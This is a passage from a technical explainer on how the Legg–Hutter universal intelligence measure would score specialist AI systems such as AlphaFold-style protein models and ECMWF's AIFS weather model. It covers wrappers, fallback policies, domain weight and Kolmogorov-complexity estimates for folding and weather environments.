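# How the Legg–Hutter universal intelligence measure scores superhuman specialist AI systems

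## The universal intelligence measure and two specialist systems

The universal intelligence measure, or Legg–Hutter measure, is a mathematical definition of intelligence for any system that can receive information and act on it, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed it in the 2000s. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions by psychologists and other experts into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of it mathematically. The measure gives each system a single number, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon). This number is the sum of the system's scores on every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily.

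The measure still serves as a reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place human-level and superhuman general AI on its scale in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, though they say they do not mean the score literally.

A specialist system performs very well in one domain and has no designed behaviour outside it, so its place on such a scale is not obvious. Some of the most impressive recent AI systems are specialists. Protein-structure models predict a molecule's shape about as accurately as a laboratory can measure it, and machine-learned weather models outperform physics simulations on many measures. Legg and Hutter expected specialists such as the chess computer Deep Blue to score low, but how far that applies to the newer systems depends on the details of the measure's definition.

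### Agents, environments and rewards

In the definition, the agent is the system being evaluated, and the environment is whatever the agent interacts with. The environment also determines the task. In each cycle, the environment sends an observation and a reward (a number from 0 to 1), and the agent responds with an action. The history is the growing record of these signals, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on.

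Formally, an agent or policy, π, is any rule that maps the history so far to the next action, or to a probability for each possible action if the rule involves chance. An environment, μ, is a rule that maps the history to probabilities for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter place no condition on how the agent works internally, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

The measure uses rewards because a tester cannot rely on explaining the task in words. Animal trainers use food for the same reason. As students of animal intelligence already knew, a low score under this method may mean that the agent could not do the task, or only that it never found out what the task was.

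A very small environment from the 2007 paper shows the pieces at work. The agent has two actions, up and down. The observation is always empty, so the agent receives nothing but its reward. In cycle k the environment pays 2^(−k) if the agent's last two actions differed, and 0 if they were the same. No comparison is possible until the agent has acted twice, so let the first two rewards be zero. The first payment, 1/8, can then come in cycle 3. Here is the game for an agent that alternates and for one that always chooses up:

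| Cycle | Alternating agent: reward, then action | Constant agent: reward, then action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, up | 0, up |
| 2 | 0, down | 0, up |
| 3 | 1/8, up | 0, up |
| 4 | 1/16, down | 0, up |
| 5 | 1/32, up | 0, up |
| Total over all cycles | 1/4 | 0 |

An agent that chooses each action by coin toss alternates half the time, so its expected total reward is 1/8. An agent that repeats its first action once and then always alternates also earns 1/8, and each further repetition at the start halves its total again. So the game is easy, but slow learners score poorly. It also doesn't test flexibility, because an agent hard-coded to alternate earns the full 1/4 here but would earn nothing in the opposite game, which rewards repetition. A measure of general ability therefore has to include many environments.

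### Why total reward stops at 1

The measure uses the value V(π, μ), the expected total reward that agent π collects in environment μ over the whole interaction. It is an average because the agent and the environment may each behave randomly. In the alternating game, V is 1/4 for the first agent in the table and 0 for the second.

Legg and Hutter require that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. The interaction has no last cycle, so without some limit every agent's total could be infinite, making comparison impossible. Ending the interaction after a fixed number of cycles is a poor alternative, because the ranking can depend on the number chosen. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 cycles but trails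 by about 900 to 936 after 1,000.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems with rewards, usually deal with this by discounting, which means multiplying a reward by a fixed factor such as 0.95 for each step into the future. But with a factor of 0.95, an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. (Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.) The factor would also be a free parameter, so each value would give a different intelligence measure, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single one. With the cap, the weight of early rewards relative to late ones can differ between environments and is part of each environment's definition, as with the halving rewards in the alternating game. The cap also puts all environments on the same scale, which matters for specialists because no environment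 can dominate the score just by giving larger rewards.

Legg and Hutter (2006) argue in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that reward can be limited in the universe as well as in a game, because the limit applies to a goal system. In their view, the universe itself gives no rewards. Reward is a goal system's interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when a person touches something hot.

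### The formula and its weights

All of this goes into one sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where μ runs over every environment in the set E.

E contains all computable environments that respect the cap. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in one of them, K(μ) is the complexity of that environment in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. Σ adds up the weighted totals. An environment is computable if some program can work out its probabilities. Legg and Hutter wanted the widest possible set, but some probability rules have no finite description and so could not be used in a test run on a computer. The set still includes environments with coin tosses, because a short program can state that heads and tails each have probability one half, even though no program can produce a truly random sequence.

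K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A large object can have a lower K than a small one. The Python program `print("0"*10**12)` produces a string of a trillion zeros, and it has 17 characters, or 136 bits at eight bits per character. A record of 1,000 coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is a much shorter string. But it almost certainly has no pattern that a program could use, so its shortest program more or less spells the string out and is roughly 1,000 bits long. This is because there are 2^1000 such strings but fewer than 2^990 programs that are more than ten bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have such a program.

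K ignores running time, so a program that takes a billion years counts the same as an equally long one that finishes at once. Also, no general procedure can compute K. Anyone who writes a program that outputs an object has shown that the object's K is at most the length of that program, but in general nobody can rule out that a shorter program exists.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The measure fixes the language by using a reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine can lengthen an object's shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two machines, which is the same for every object. Legg and Hutter expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines, but Υ still depends on the choice of machine. They number all computable environments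 in one list and define an environment's complexity as the Kolmogorov complexity of its number.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight. The simplicity weighting gives each environment μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest program. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024 and thirty by about a billion. No program the reference machine accepts is the opening stretch of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. V is also at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

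Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent in an unknown environment has only its history to go on, and many different rules will fit it. Ordinary intelligence tests already reward this preference for simplicity. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

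Following Occam's razor does not guarantee success. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, so it is plainly the intelligent answer in the thirteenth, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who gives it. An unintelligent player who says "No" survives by luck. A good test should therefore reward following the razor on average over many environments. The simplicity weighting does this because it makes simple explanations right more often than complicated ones.

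The measure weights each environment by its complexity, not by how hard it is to do well in. A complex environment can still be easy, since it may give full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about its environment, and a hypothesis describes the whole environment rather than a way of getting reward in it.

This argument supports rewarding a certain habit of inference, but it gives no reason to think that an environment's weight depends on how useful success in it is. Readers who care about useful tasks may find the set E too broad. Genewein and colleagues mention restricting it to tasks of "current and future human interest", but warn that a strict limit of this sort would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ. AIXI considers every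 computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and by its fit with the history, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

Neither AIXI nor Υ is computable. Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition, not a practical test. A practical test could only estimate the score from a finite sample of environments, so nobody can look up the score of a protein model. Researchers can prove general statements about scores, work through examples with assumed complexities, or run agents on computable approximations of the measure, but the results of these methods are not equally authoritative.

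### A protein-structure model

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does in a cell depends on that shape. Finding the shape in a laboratory is laborious. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, researchers must purify the protein, find conditions under which it forms crystals (if the method needs them), and locate the atoms with a technique such as X-ray crystallography.

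A protein-structure model starts from a protein's amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold systems also take in an alignment of similar sequences from other organisms. The similarities and differences among these sequences hold clues about the protein's shape. The model outputs three-dimensional coordinates and an estimate of how reliable they are.

The standard test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994. Its organisers release only the sequences of proteins whose laboratory structures are not yet public. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors score them blind against the laboratory results. The 2026 round, CASP17, ended with a conference in Rome. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua on 30 November, lists several first places for a joint team from Nankai University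 and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including one for the overall accuracy of single-protein structures. These rankings do not measure how accurate the predictions were. The assessors publish their full papers later in a journal, and the latest round with such papers is CASP16, from 2024.

CASP's usual score for a single protein, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one, take the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and average the four percentages. Scores jumped in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, compare the best prediction for each target in the 2020, 2022 and 2024 rounds. In 2020 the median was above 90 and the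 mean only slightly below it. Scores improved a little in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 was available by then. They attribute the lack of improvement to the measure, since for most proteins the agreement is probably as high as the uncertainty of the experiments allows. CASP (2026) also describes the 2024 results as a sign of a plateau.

These scores use the best submission from any group for each protein, so they slightly overstate how well any single system performed. The best individual entry, an automatic server named Yang-Server, scored slightly lower, and AlphaFold 3 scored slightly below that.

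Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that the best model had the right overall fold even for the hardest single-protein targets. One of the remaining errors involved a piece of a bird-virus protein that the experimenters had cut at places where it isn't cut in nature. In the laboratory structure, one end of the chain folds back and joins a flat sheet, but most predictions left that end as an extended helix. The assessors suspect that cutting the protein changed its shape and that current methods are insensitive to such cuts.

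Performance drops quickly on problems similar to predicting the structure of single proteins. For complexes of several proteins, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a typical score of about 0.8 out of 1 for the contacts between the proteins. For RNA, almost all predictions were poor unless a similar known structure was available as a template.

### A machine-learned weather model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two kinds of global forecast side by side. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) simulates the atmosphere using the laws of physics, while its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned from past data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next.

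Such a model takes as input an analysis, which is a best estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment, given as values on a grid at many heights. It predicts the state a few hours later. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the AIFS forecasts up to 15 days ahead by taking its own prediction as the next input and repeating the step. According to ECMWF, the second version of the ensemble model still takes its starting state from the physics-based IFS, on a grid with points about 31 km apart.

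The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, went into operation on 1 July 2025. It produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to give users a range of possible outcomes. ECMWF (2025) announced that it outperforms the best physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature, with gains of up to 20%, although it works at a lower resolution. ECMWF tested the forecasts against IFS analyses and observations from weather balloons and surface stations.

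The 20% figure needs some caution because it is the largest gain rather than the average, comes from the organisation that built the model, and applies to the versions of mid-2025. The physics-based forecasts have also improved. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports a 10% reduction in the ensemble's errors for near-surface temperature and wind. In 2026 ECMWF announced upgrades to both systems together, and it continues to compare them. For August 2025 to February 2026, it compared the two ensembles on temperature two metres above the ground outside the tropics, using the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a whole range of forecasts lies from what happened.

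### What "superhuman" means for these systems

Genewein and colleagues say AlphaFold is not an artificial superintelligence because it is superhuman in only one domain. "Superhuman" had a plain meaning for Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Protein and weather models have no comparable human opponent. Nobody can work out in their head the coordinates of several hundred amino acids or the temperature over a continent ten days from now, so outperforming an unaided person would be trivial.

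Protein models are compared with laboratory experiments, which also supply the answers used for scoring. A model can therefore match an experiment but cannot score above it, and it loses points for a correct prediction where the measurement is wrong. This seems to happen, since Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the CASP16 assessor for electron microscopy structures used computed models to suggest possible improvements to three of the experimental ones. The evidence supports the claim that the best predictions for most single proteins are about as good as a measurement.

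The learned weather model is compared with a physics simulation, and both are scored against the weather that follows. The learned model can therefore outperform the simulation, and on many measures it has. However, some of the data used for scoring are IFS analyses, which the physics-based system helps to produce.

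## How a prediction model becomes an agent that can be scored

The universal intelligence measure scores policies, and a policy must have an action for every possible history. A protein-structure model is only a function from amino acid sequences to coordinates, so it has no output for a chess position or a row of zeros, and it does nothing until someone runs it. Specialist tests don't depend on how a model handles other inputs, since CASP tests protein models on proteins and ECMWF tests weather models on forecasts. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) argues more generally that an agent has to act before anyone can measure its intelligence, because observers can judge actions objectively but not internal processes.

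Before a prediction model can be scored, someone has to write a wrapper, a program that turns the model into a policy. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't specify the wrapper's design, which can affect the score far more than the model's accuracy does.

### A wrapper for a protein model

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment each send one symbol from a finite set per cycle. Proteins vary in length, so a sequence and its predicted structure each take many cycles to send. Suppose the symbols are letters, digits, plus and minus signs, a blank and an end marker.

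The wrapper must first recognise a protein sequence. Biologists write each of the twenty standard amino acids as one letter, such as A for alanine and G for glycine. In the simplest design, the wrapper waits for an end marker, checks whether everything since the previous marker consists of these letters, and if so runs the model on them. AlphaFold also needs an alignment of similar sequences, so the wrapper must either contain a sequence database or rely on the environment to send the alignment. The time this takes does not affect the score. Schaul and colleagues note that two agents that act identically get the same Υ even if one needs far more computation.

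The wrapper then writes the output as a string of actions, one character per action. Suppose it gives the position of one atom per amino acid, to a tenth of an ångström. Each coordinate takes four characters, a sign and three digits, so +123 means 12.3 ångströms. A protein of 100 amino acids takes 100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 actions. Rounding moves no atom by more than 0.09 ångströms, far less than CASP's tightest threshold of 1 ångström. The wrapper needs no separate memory to keep its place, because the history a policy receives includes every character written so far.

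While the wrapper writes, the environment sends blanks and rewards of zero. After the last character, the environment compares the prediction with the measured structure, computes GDT_TS and gives a reward of that score divided by 100. A model that scores 90 on a single protein receives 0.9. An environment that sets an endless series of proteins must keep the total reward within the cap, so it might multiply the first protein's reward by 1/2, the second's by 1/4 and so on. A model that scored 90 on all of them would receive 0.9 in total. In both cases the environment's program must contain the measured structures or some way of computing them, which tends to make the program long.

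The environment also has to be able to read the wrapper's output format. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's account of AIXI, suggests treating an illegal move in a game as a loss, and a protein environment could likewise give zero for a string it cannot read. But the set E contains environments with every computable convention. One might expect coordinates in nanometres. Another might expect them in the order y, x, z, and would read a prediction written in the order x, y, z as its mirror image. No rotation turns a chain into its mirror image, so the model would lose much of its score even though it had found the right shape. A learner could discover the convention from its rewards, but the wrapped model always uses the one its programmer chose.

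*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes supervised learning, or learning from examples, in a similar way. The environment shows some question-answer pairs as examples and others with the answer missing, and it gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The paper argues informally that AIXI could learn the relation between questions and answers from the examples alone. It would need rewards only to learn that it should supply the missing answers, which takes very little information. A wrapped protein model has already learned the relation from known structures, and the programmer hand-codes the task of supplying answers.

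### What changes for weather

A weather wrapper follows the same steps with much larger inputs and outputs. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, so the 31 km grid that AIFS ENS starts from has roughly 530,000 points, each with several quantities at many heights. At one character per cycle, the wrapper would need millions of cycles to read a single analysis. The output is even longer because the system produces 51 forecasts at a time.

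The continuous ranked probability score also needs converting, because it is an error, where smaller is better, and a reward must be a number from 0 to 1 that grows with success. One possible conversion is 1/(1 + error), which gives 1 for a perfect forecast and 1/2 for an error of one degree. The measure doesn't require choosing a single conversion, because each computable one defines a different environment and E contains them all.

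The reward for a protein prediction can arrive as soon as the wrapper has finished writing the prediction, but the reward for a ten-day forecast cannot arrive until the analysis for that day does. By then the agent has issued many more forecasts, whose rewards are still pending. The formalism allows this because each reward belongs to a cycle and need not relate to the latest action. A learner would have to work out which of its earlier actions had earned the reward. The delay does not affect a wrapped weather model whose forecasts do not depend on rewards.

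Forecasts do not affect the atmosphere, so the agent's predictions would affect its rewards but not its observations. This makes forecasting simpler than most tasks an agent can face. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* shows that when predicting a sequence with known probabilities, an agent maximizes its total reward by always picking the most probable next symbol, so it never has to give up reward now to learn something useful for later.

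Unlike forecasting, searching for the smallest value of a function can require exploration. In an example from the same paper, a function has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and its value at each is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The agent tries 0 and gets 2. The expected value at 1 is 2.5, so an agent that considers only its next result will keep choosing 0 and never find out whether 1 gives a smaller value. A forecaster never faces this choice, because the next analysis arrives whatever it predicts. A system can therefore forecast very well without being able to explore, and a wrapped weather model has to rely on its fallback policy wherever exploration helps.

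### How much of the score comes from the fallback

The fallback policy decides what the wrapped specialist does when its input does not belong to its domain. Since Υ is a sum over environments, the specialist's score splits into the score that the fallback would get by itself and a correction:

Υ(specialist) = Υ(fallback) + Σ 2^(−K(μ)) [V(specialist, μ) − V(fallback, μ)]

This equation holds for any two policies, because it only adds and subtracts the fallback's score. It is useful here because most of the terms in the sum are zero. Until the recognition rule first fires, the specialist and the fallback choose actions with the same probabilities, so the environment's responses have the same probabilities too. In an environment where the rule never fires, the two policies therefore earn the same expected total.

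In the remaining environments, both totals lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between −1 and 1. The correction can therefore be no larger, in either direction, than the total weight of those environments:

|Υ(specialist) − Υ(fallback)| ≤ W

The domain weight W is the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) over every environment μ in which the wrapped specialist ever acts differently from its fallback. This sum does not include the model's accuracy. A perfect protein model and a random digit generator in the same wrapper will have scores that differ by at most W.

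Suppose, for example, that W is 2^(−30), a little under a billionth, and that one fallback scores 0.2 and another 0.3. Replacing the first fallback with the second raises the specialist's score by about 0.1, while replacing a useless protein model with a perfect one raises it by less than a billionth. The real value of W depends on how short a program for a protein or weather task can be, but whenever W is small compared with the fallback's score, nearly all of the specialist's score comes from the fallback.

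The simplest fallback is a constant action, such as sending a blank every time. Other options are to choose actions at random or to use a simple learner that repeats an action if it earned a reward and switches if it did not. Two small games with the actions up and down show how these fallbacks differ. One game rewards only up, and the other rewards only down. In both, the rewarded action earns 1/2 if taken in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on, and each reward arrives one cycle later. The constant agent always chooses up, and the learner starts with up.

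| Fallback | Game that pays for up | Game that pays for down | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant action | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Random actions | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Simple learner | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The learner misses the first reward in the second game and gets every reward after that. The constant and random fallbacks score the same on average, but either can do better in a particular game. The coin-tosser did better than the constant agent in the alternating game, but in the opposite game, which rewards repetition, the constant agent would get 1/4 and the coin-tosser 1/8. Neither fallback uses its rewards to choose actions, which matters more in versions of the measure that allow negative rewards.

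Legg and Hutter say that the random agent has the lowest score of any agent that is not actively trying to do badly. Its score is still above zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does. A wrapped protein model with a constant fallback action also collects these rewards, so part of its score has nothing to do with proteins.

Legg and Hutter's remarks on Deep Blue also assume a particular fallback, though they do not describe one. They say that Deep Blue would earn low reward in every environment except chess because it only plays chess. That is true if it sends nothing useful when its input is not a chess position. If an engineer gave it a learner as its fallback, its score would be within W of the learner's, where W now covers the environments that trigger its chess program.

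A wrapped specialist would still need a fallback in a more practical test. Schaul and colleagues propose a finite version of the measure with a learning phase, in which rewards do not count, followed by an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch, so a system that does not learn can go straight to the evaluation. But an agent that never switches scores zero, and a wrapped specialist that only sends blanks would never switch, so its programmer would have to add the switch as well.

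### When the recognition rule fires by mistake

W counts every environment in which the recognition rule applies, and some of these have nothing to do with proteins. The simple rule above would accept ordinary text as well as real proteins if the text used only the letters that stand for the twenty standard amino acids. The word WEATHER, for example, is a valid amino acid sequence.

The most serious false alarms come from very simple environments, because these carry the most weight. A row of fifty As is a valid sequence, and the 25-character Python program `while True: print("A"*50)` prints such rows forever, with the line break serving as the end marker. An environment that sends this stream needs only a little more code to decide its rewards. Suppose it gives a reward of 0.001 for each of the first 1,000 actions that is a blank. A fallback that always sends blanks gets the full reward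 of 1. The wrapped specialist sends 50 blanks, sees the first end marker and starts writing the coordinates of a protein made of fifty alanines. That takes 600 actions, during which more rows arrive, so it never catches up. It gets only 0.05, so in this environment adding the protein model to the fallback lowers the score.

If the same environment gave a reward of 1/2 for the first blank, 1/4 for the second and so on, the false alarm would hardly matter, because less than a quadrillionth of the reward would remain after 50 blanks. In general, the model can change the expected total in an environment by no more than the reward still available when the rule first fires, averaged over all the ways the interaction can go. This limit is tighter than W, which counts every affected environment at its full weight.

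The difference between the two limits matters most for environments that send random letters. Given unlimited time, random letters will spell any sequence, so they will trigger even a strict rule, and W will include these environments. To prevent this, the wrapper could run the model only if the interaction opens with an agreed code. With a 40-bit code, fewer than one in a trillion random streams would trigger the model, and the tighter limit would count them at that rate. But the wrapped model would then earn nothing extra in protein environments that do not use the code.

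W therefore depends on the wrapper as well as the network. A loose rule makes W large, but much of the added weight comes from environments where the coordinates are meaningless. In those environments, the model's effect on the score is accidental, and usually negative if the fallback was doing well.

### Where the system ends

One objection is that the wrapper is not part of the model. AlphaFold's developers built a structure predictor, so it seems unfair to judge their work by what someone else's program does with a row of As. The reply depends on which system the score is meant to describe.

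If the system is the network alone, its universal intelligence score is undefined, not zero, because Υ is defined only for policies and the network is not one. Schaul and colleagues point out that the same formula can also be used with a smaller set of environments, such as a single domain. A network with the right input and output format could then score very well, and its fallback would hardly matter. But that score would measure how good it is at protein prediction, which CASP already measures.

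If the system is the network together with its interface, it can be scored, and the wrapper contributes to the score. This fits Legg and Hutter's own position. They defend it against the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about a system that seems to understand without really doing so, by saying that what matters is the abilities of "the system as a whole". But someone still has to decide what the system includes. Legg and Hutter note that Deep Blue would be useless after a change to the rules of chess "without significant human intervention", which places the engineers outside the system. With AlphaFold, a scientist usually does the wrapper's work by deciding which sequences to submit and dealing with everything else. If the system includes the scientist, the score mostly reflects the scientist's abilities.

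The network can also be a tool that a general AI agent uses. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). They treat an agent as a language model together with its harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its actions. Their agents had access to the files of several specialist models and had to choose one, write the code to run it and submit an answer within 5 to 20 minutes.

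One task was to predict which bases pair up in 300 RNA sequences. On a score with a maximum of 1, the language model alone got 0.000 and the specialist got 0.735. The agents averaged 0.628 in the 62% of runs that finished in time. Another task had 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, and its specialist was a small, older language model. The specialist got 67% right, while the agents' own language model got 97%. Yet the agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%.

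These benchmark results are not values of Υ, but the decomposition describes the arrangement well. The language-model agent is the fallback, and its decision to run a specialist is the recognition rule. The correction was positive for RNA and negative for astronomy, where the agents turned to the specialist far too readily. How much the agents were told about the specialist affected the results more than the size of their language model did. Even among serious attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of the same configuration. Wiedmann and colleagues covered only four tasks in two scientific fields, but their results are a good reason to score a whole configuration instead of the network inside it.

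A specialist by definition has no designed behaviour outside its domain, so adding a learning algorithm as a fallback for other environments makes a more general system that contains a protein model. The protein network with a plain interface and a constant or random fallback fits the definition, and it remains a specialist even if a general agent can run it.

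## How much weight the measure gives to protein folding and weather

A wrapped specialist's score differs from its fallback's by at most the domain weight W, however good the specialist is. For a protein model, ignoring environments that trigger the model by accident, W depends on the length of the shortest program that sets protein-folding tasks and marks the answers. Such a program needs a supply of amino acid sequences, the correct structure for each, and a scoring rule with a reward schedule.

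The scoring rule adds little to the program's length. GDT_TS requires finding the best way to lay one chain over another, but K ignores running time, so the program can try every rotation and shift on a fine grid. This would probably take a few hundred characters of code. The correct structures take up most of the length. A programmer could store them, store a trained network that predicts them, or simulate the physics that produces them.

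### Storing the structures or a trained network

The Protein Data Bank is the public archive of structures measured in laboratories. On 1 October 2026 it had 260,724 entries, of which 223,469 were proteins, peptides or viruses, according to its American data centre (RCSB PDB, 2026). Suppose each of these has 300 amino acids, and the program stores one atom per amino acid to a tenth of an ångström, the same precision as the wrapper's output. Neighbouring atoms in the chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart, so each lies on a sphere around the previous one with an area of about 180 square ångströms. At this precision the sphere has about 18,000 distinct positions, so specifying one takes about 14 bits. Identifying the amino acid as one of 20 takes another 4.3 bits. At about 18 bits each, 67 million amino acids take 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes.

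Compression would shorten the list, since many entries are near copies and proteins reuse the same local shapes. But even compressing it tenfold would leave more than 100 million bits. The list also keeps growing. The archive had 246,905 structures at the start of the year, according to RCSB PDB's *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026), so it gained roughly 14,000 in nine months.

A program could store far fewer proteins, and by the same arithmetic one protein of 100 amino acids takes about 1,800 bits. But an agent with no ability to predict structures can get full marks in a one-protein environment by always sending the same coordinates. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proves more generally that for any agent and any single environment without randomness, another agent ignores everything it receives and earns the same total. An environment that tests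 folding therefore has to cover many proteins, and each one makes the stored list longer.

The environment could instead contain a trained network and score agents against its predictions. A network with 100 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 1.6 billion bits, so it is no shorter than the list. The environment would also count the network's mistakes as correct answers.

But a program can recompute the parameters instead of storing them if it contains the training data, the training code and a seed for the random choices. K doesn't include training time. A network's complexity therefore can't be much greater than that of its training data and code, however many parameters it has. For a protein model, that limit depends mainly on the list of known structures, unless some shorter program can generate the data.

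### Simulating the physics

Proteins fold because of forces between their atoms and the surrounding water, so a program that applies the laws of physics can work out the structure of any protein from its sequence without storing any structures.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimates how long a program for all known physics would be. He takes the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and all forces except gravity, and adds gravity. The equations fit on one line, and the twenty or so measured constants bring this to a page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics takes a third. He estimates that a working program would take about ten pages, which is 20,000 characters or 160,000 bits. He conjectures that the shortest program might be only a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits.

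Hutter calls these numbers a rule-of-thumb guess. He says the theory's axioms are probably inconsistent and that it isn't immediately clear how to turn them into a program. His estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even at the higher figure, the program is thousands of times shorter than the list of structures. It doesn't need separate rules for chemical bonds or water, because Hutter treats all of chemistry as a consequence of the physics.

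Folding also needs only part of known physics, namely quantum mechanics, electric forces, and the masses and charges of electrons and of the nuclei of five elements (hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur). It also needs a temperature and a description of the amino acids. The twenty standard amino acids share a backbone, and their side chains take about 130 characters, or roughly 1,000 bits, in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. A tighter code might halve that. A total of 300 bits for a folding environment is therefore extremely optimistic, and 1,000 bits is still optimistic, at least on a reference machine with no chemistry built in.

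Nobody could run this program. A computer would need 100^30,000 numbers, or 10^60,000, to store the exact quantum state of 10,000 electrons and nuclei on a grid with only 100 positions along each axis. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The memory required doesn't affect K, which depends only on the program's length. Hutter takes the same view of theories in physics. He says that quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, is a nightmare to calculate with, but that this has no bearing on its status as the theory of all chemical processes.

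For a handful of proteins, the list is still shorter. Both designs have to supply the sequences, so the list adds only the coordinates, which take 14 bits per amino acid, or 1,400 bits for a protein of 100 amino acids. If the physics takes 16,000 bits, it becomes shorter than the list at the twelfth protein, and if it takes 160,000 bits, at the 115th. Tests of general folding ability use many more proteins than that, so their shortest programs probably use physics.

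### Which proteins to ask about

A physics program still needs amino acid sequences to fold. Generating them at random takes very little code, but most random sequences don't fold into a stable shape, so there would be no correct answer to compare with the agent's. The program can filter these out by simulating each sequence from many different starting shapes and keeping it only if nearly all the runs end in the same shape. This adds perhaps a few hundred bits to the program. The rarity of foldable sequences doesn't make the program longer, because the same code can test any number of them.

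The resulting proteins would be foldable but not natural, so they would have no relatives to include in the alignment that AlphaFold uses. A protein model could therefore do worse in this environment than at CASP. The specialist's gain depends on the extra reward it earns as well as the environment's weight, so the shortest folding environment isn't necessarily the one that raises its score most.

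Natural proteins are a product of evolution, so one option is to simulate evolution as well. Hutter calculates how many bits it takes to point to a particular observer in a simulated universe. If about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed and the program numbers them by date of birth, the Sun's number takes about 75 bits. Picking Earth from the eight planets takes 3 more and picking one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. Picking one of that person's roughly 20,000 genes would add about 14 bits. Both figures are small compared with the 16,000 bits of physics.

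However, Hutter leaves random noise out of this calculation, and the noise matters for proteins. The Standard Model gives only probabilities for quantum events, so each run of the simulation would produce a different history. The star with the Sun's number would not be the Sun, and any life near it might not use the same twenty amino acids. To reproduce the real history of life, the program would have to store the outcomes of an enormous number of random events, which would take far more space than a list of protein sequences.

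The shortest program that tests an agent on real proteins probably simulates the physics and lists the natural sequences. At 4.3 bits per amino acid, the sequences of 1,000 proteins of 100 amino acids take 432,000 bits. The sequences of all 223,469 protein entries would take about 290 million bits under the earlier assumption about their length. This is a quarter of what the full list needs, but much more than the physics needs.

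### The same estimate for weather

A weather environment needs the laws of motion for air and water, a description of the Earth, a starting state and a scoring rule. The laws are the equations of fluid flow on a rotating sphere, plus rules for heat, moisture and sunlight. Much of the code in a working physics-based model approximates processes smaller than its grid, such as individual clouds. Because the measure doesn't count running time, the environment's program can use as fine a grid as needed and leave out most of these approximations.

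The starting state adds few bits to the program. The program can start with still air and a small random disturbance, then simulate a few years until the atmosphere settles into typical weather. From then on, each state is a draw from the climate's distribution. With 530,000 grid points, storing a real weather analysis instead would take about 340 million bits, assuming 5 quantities at 13 heights and 10 bits per value.

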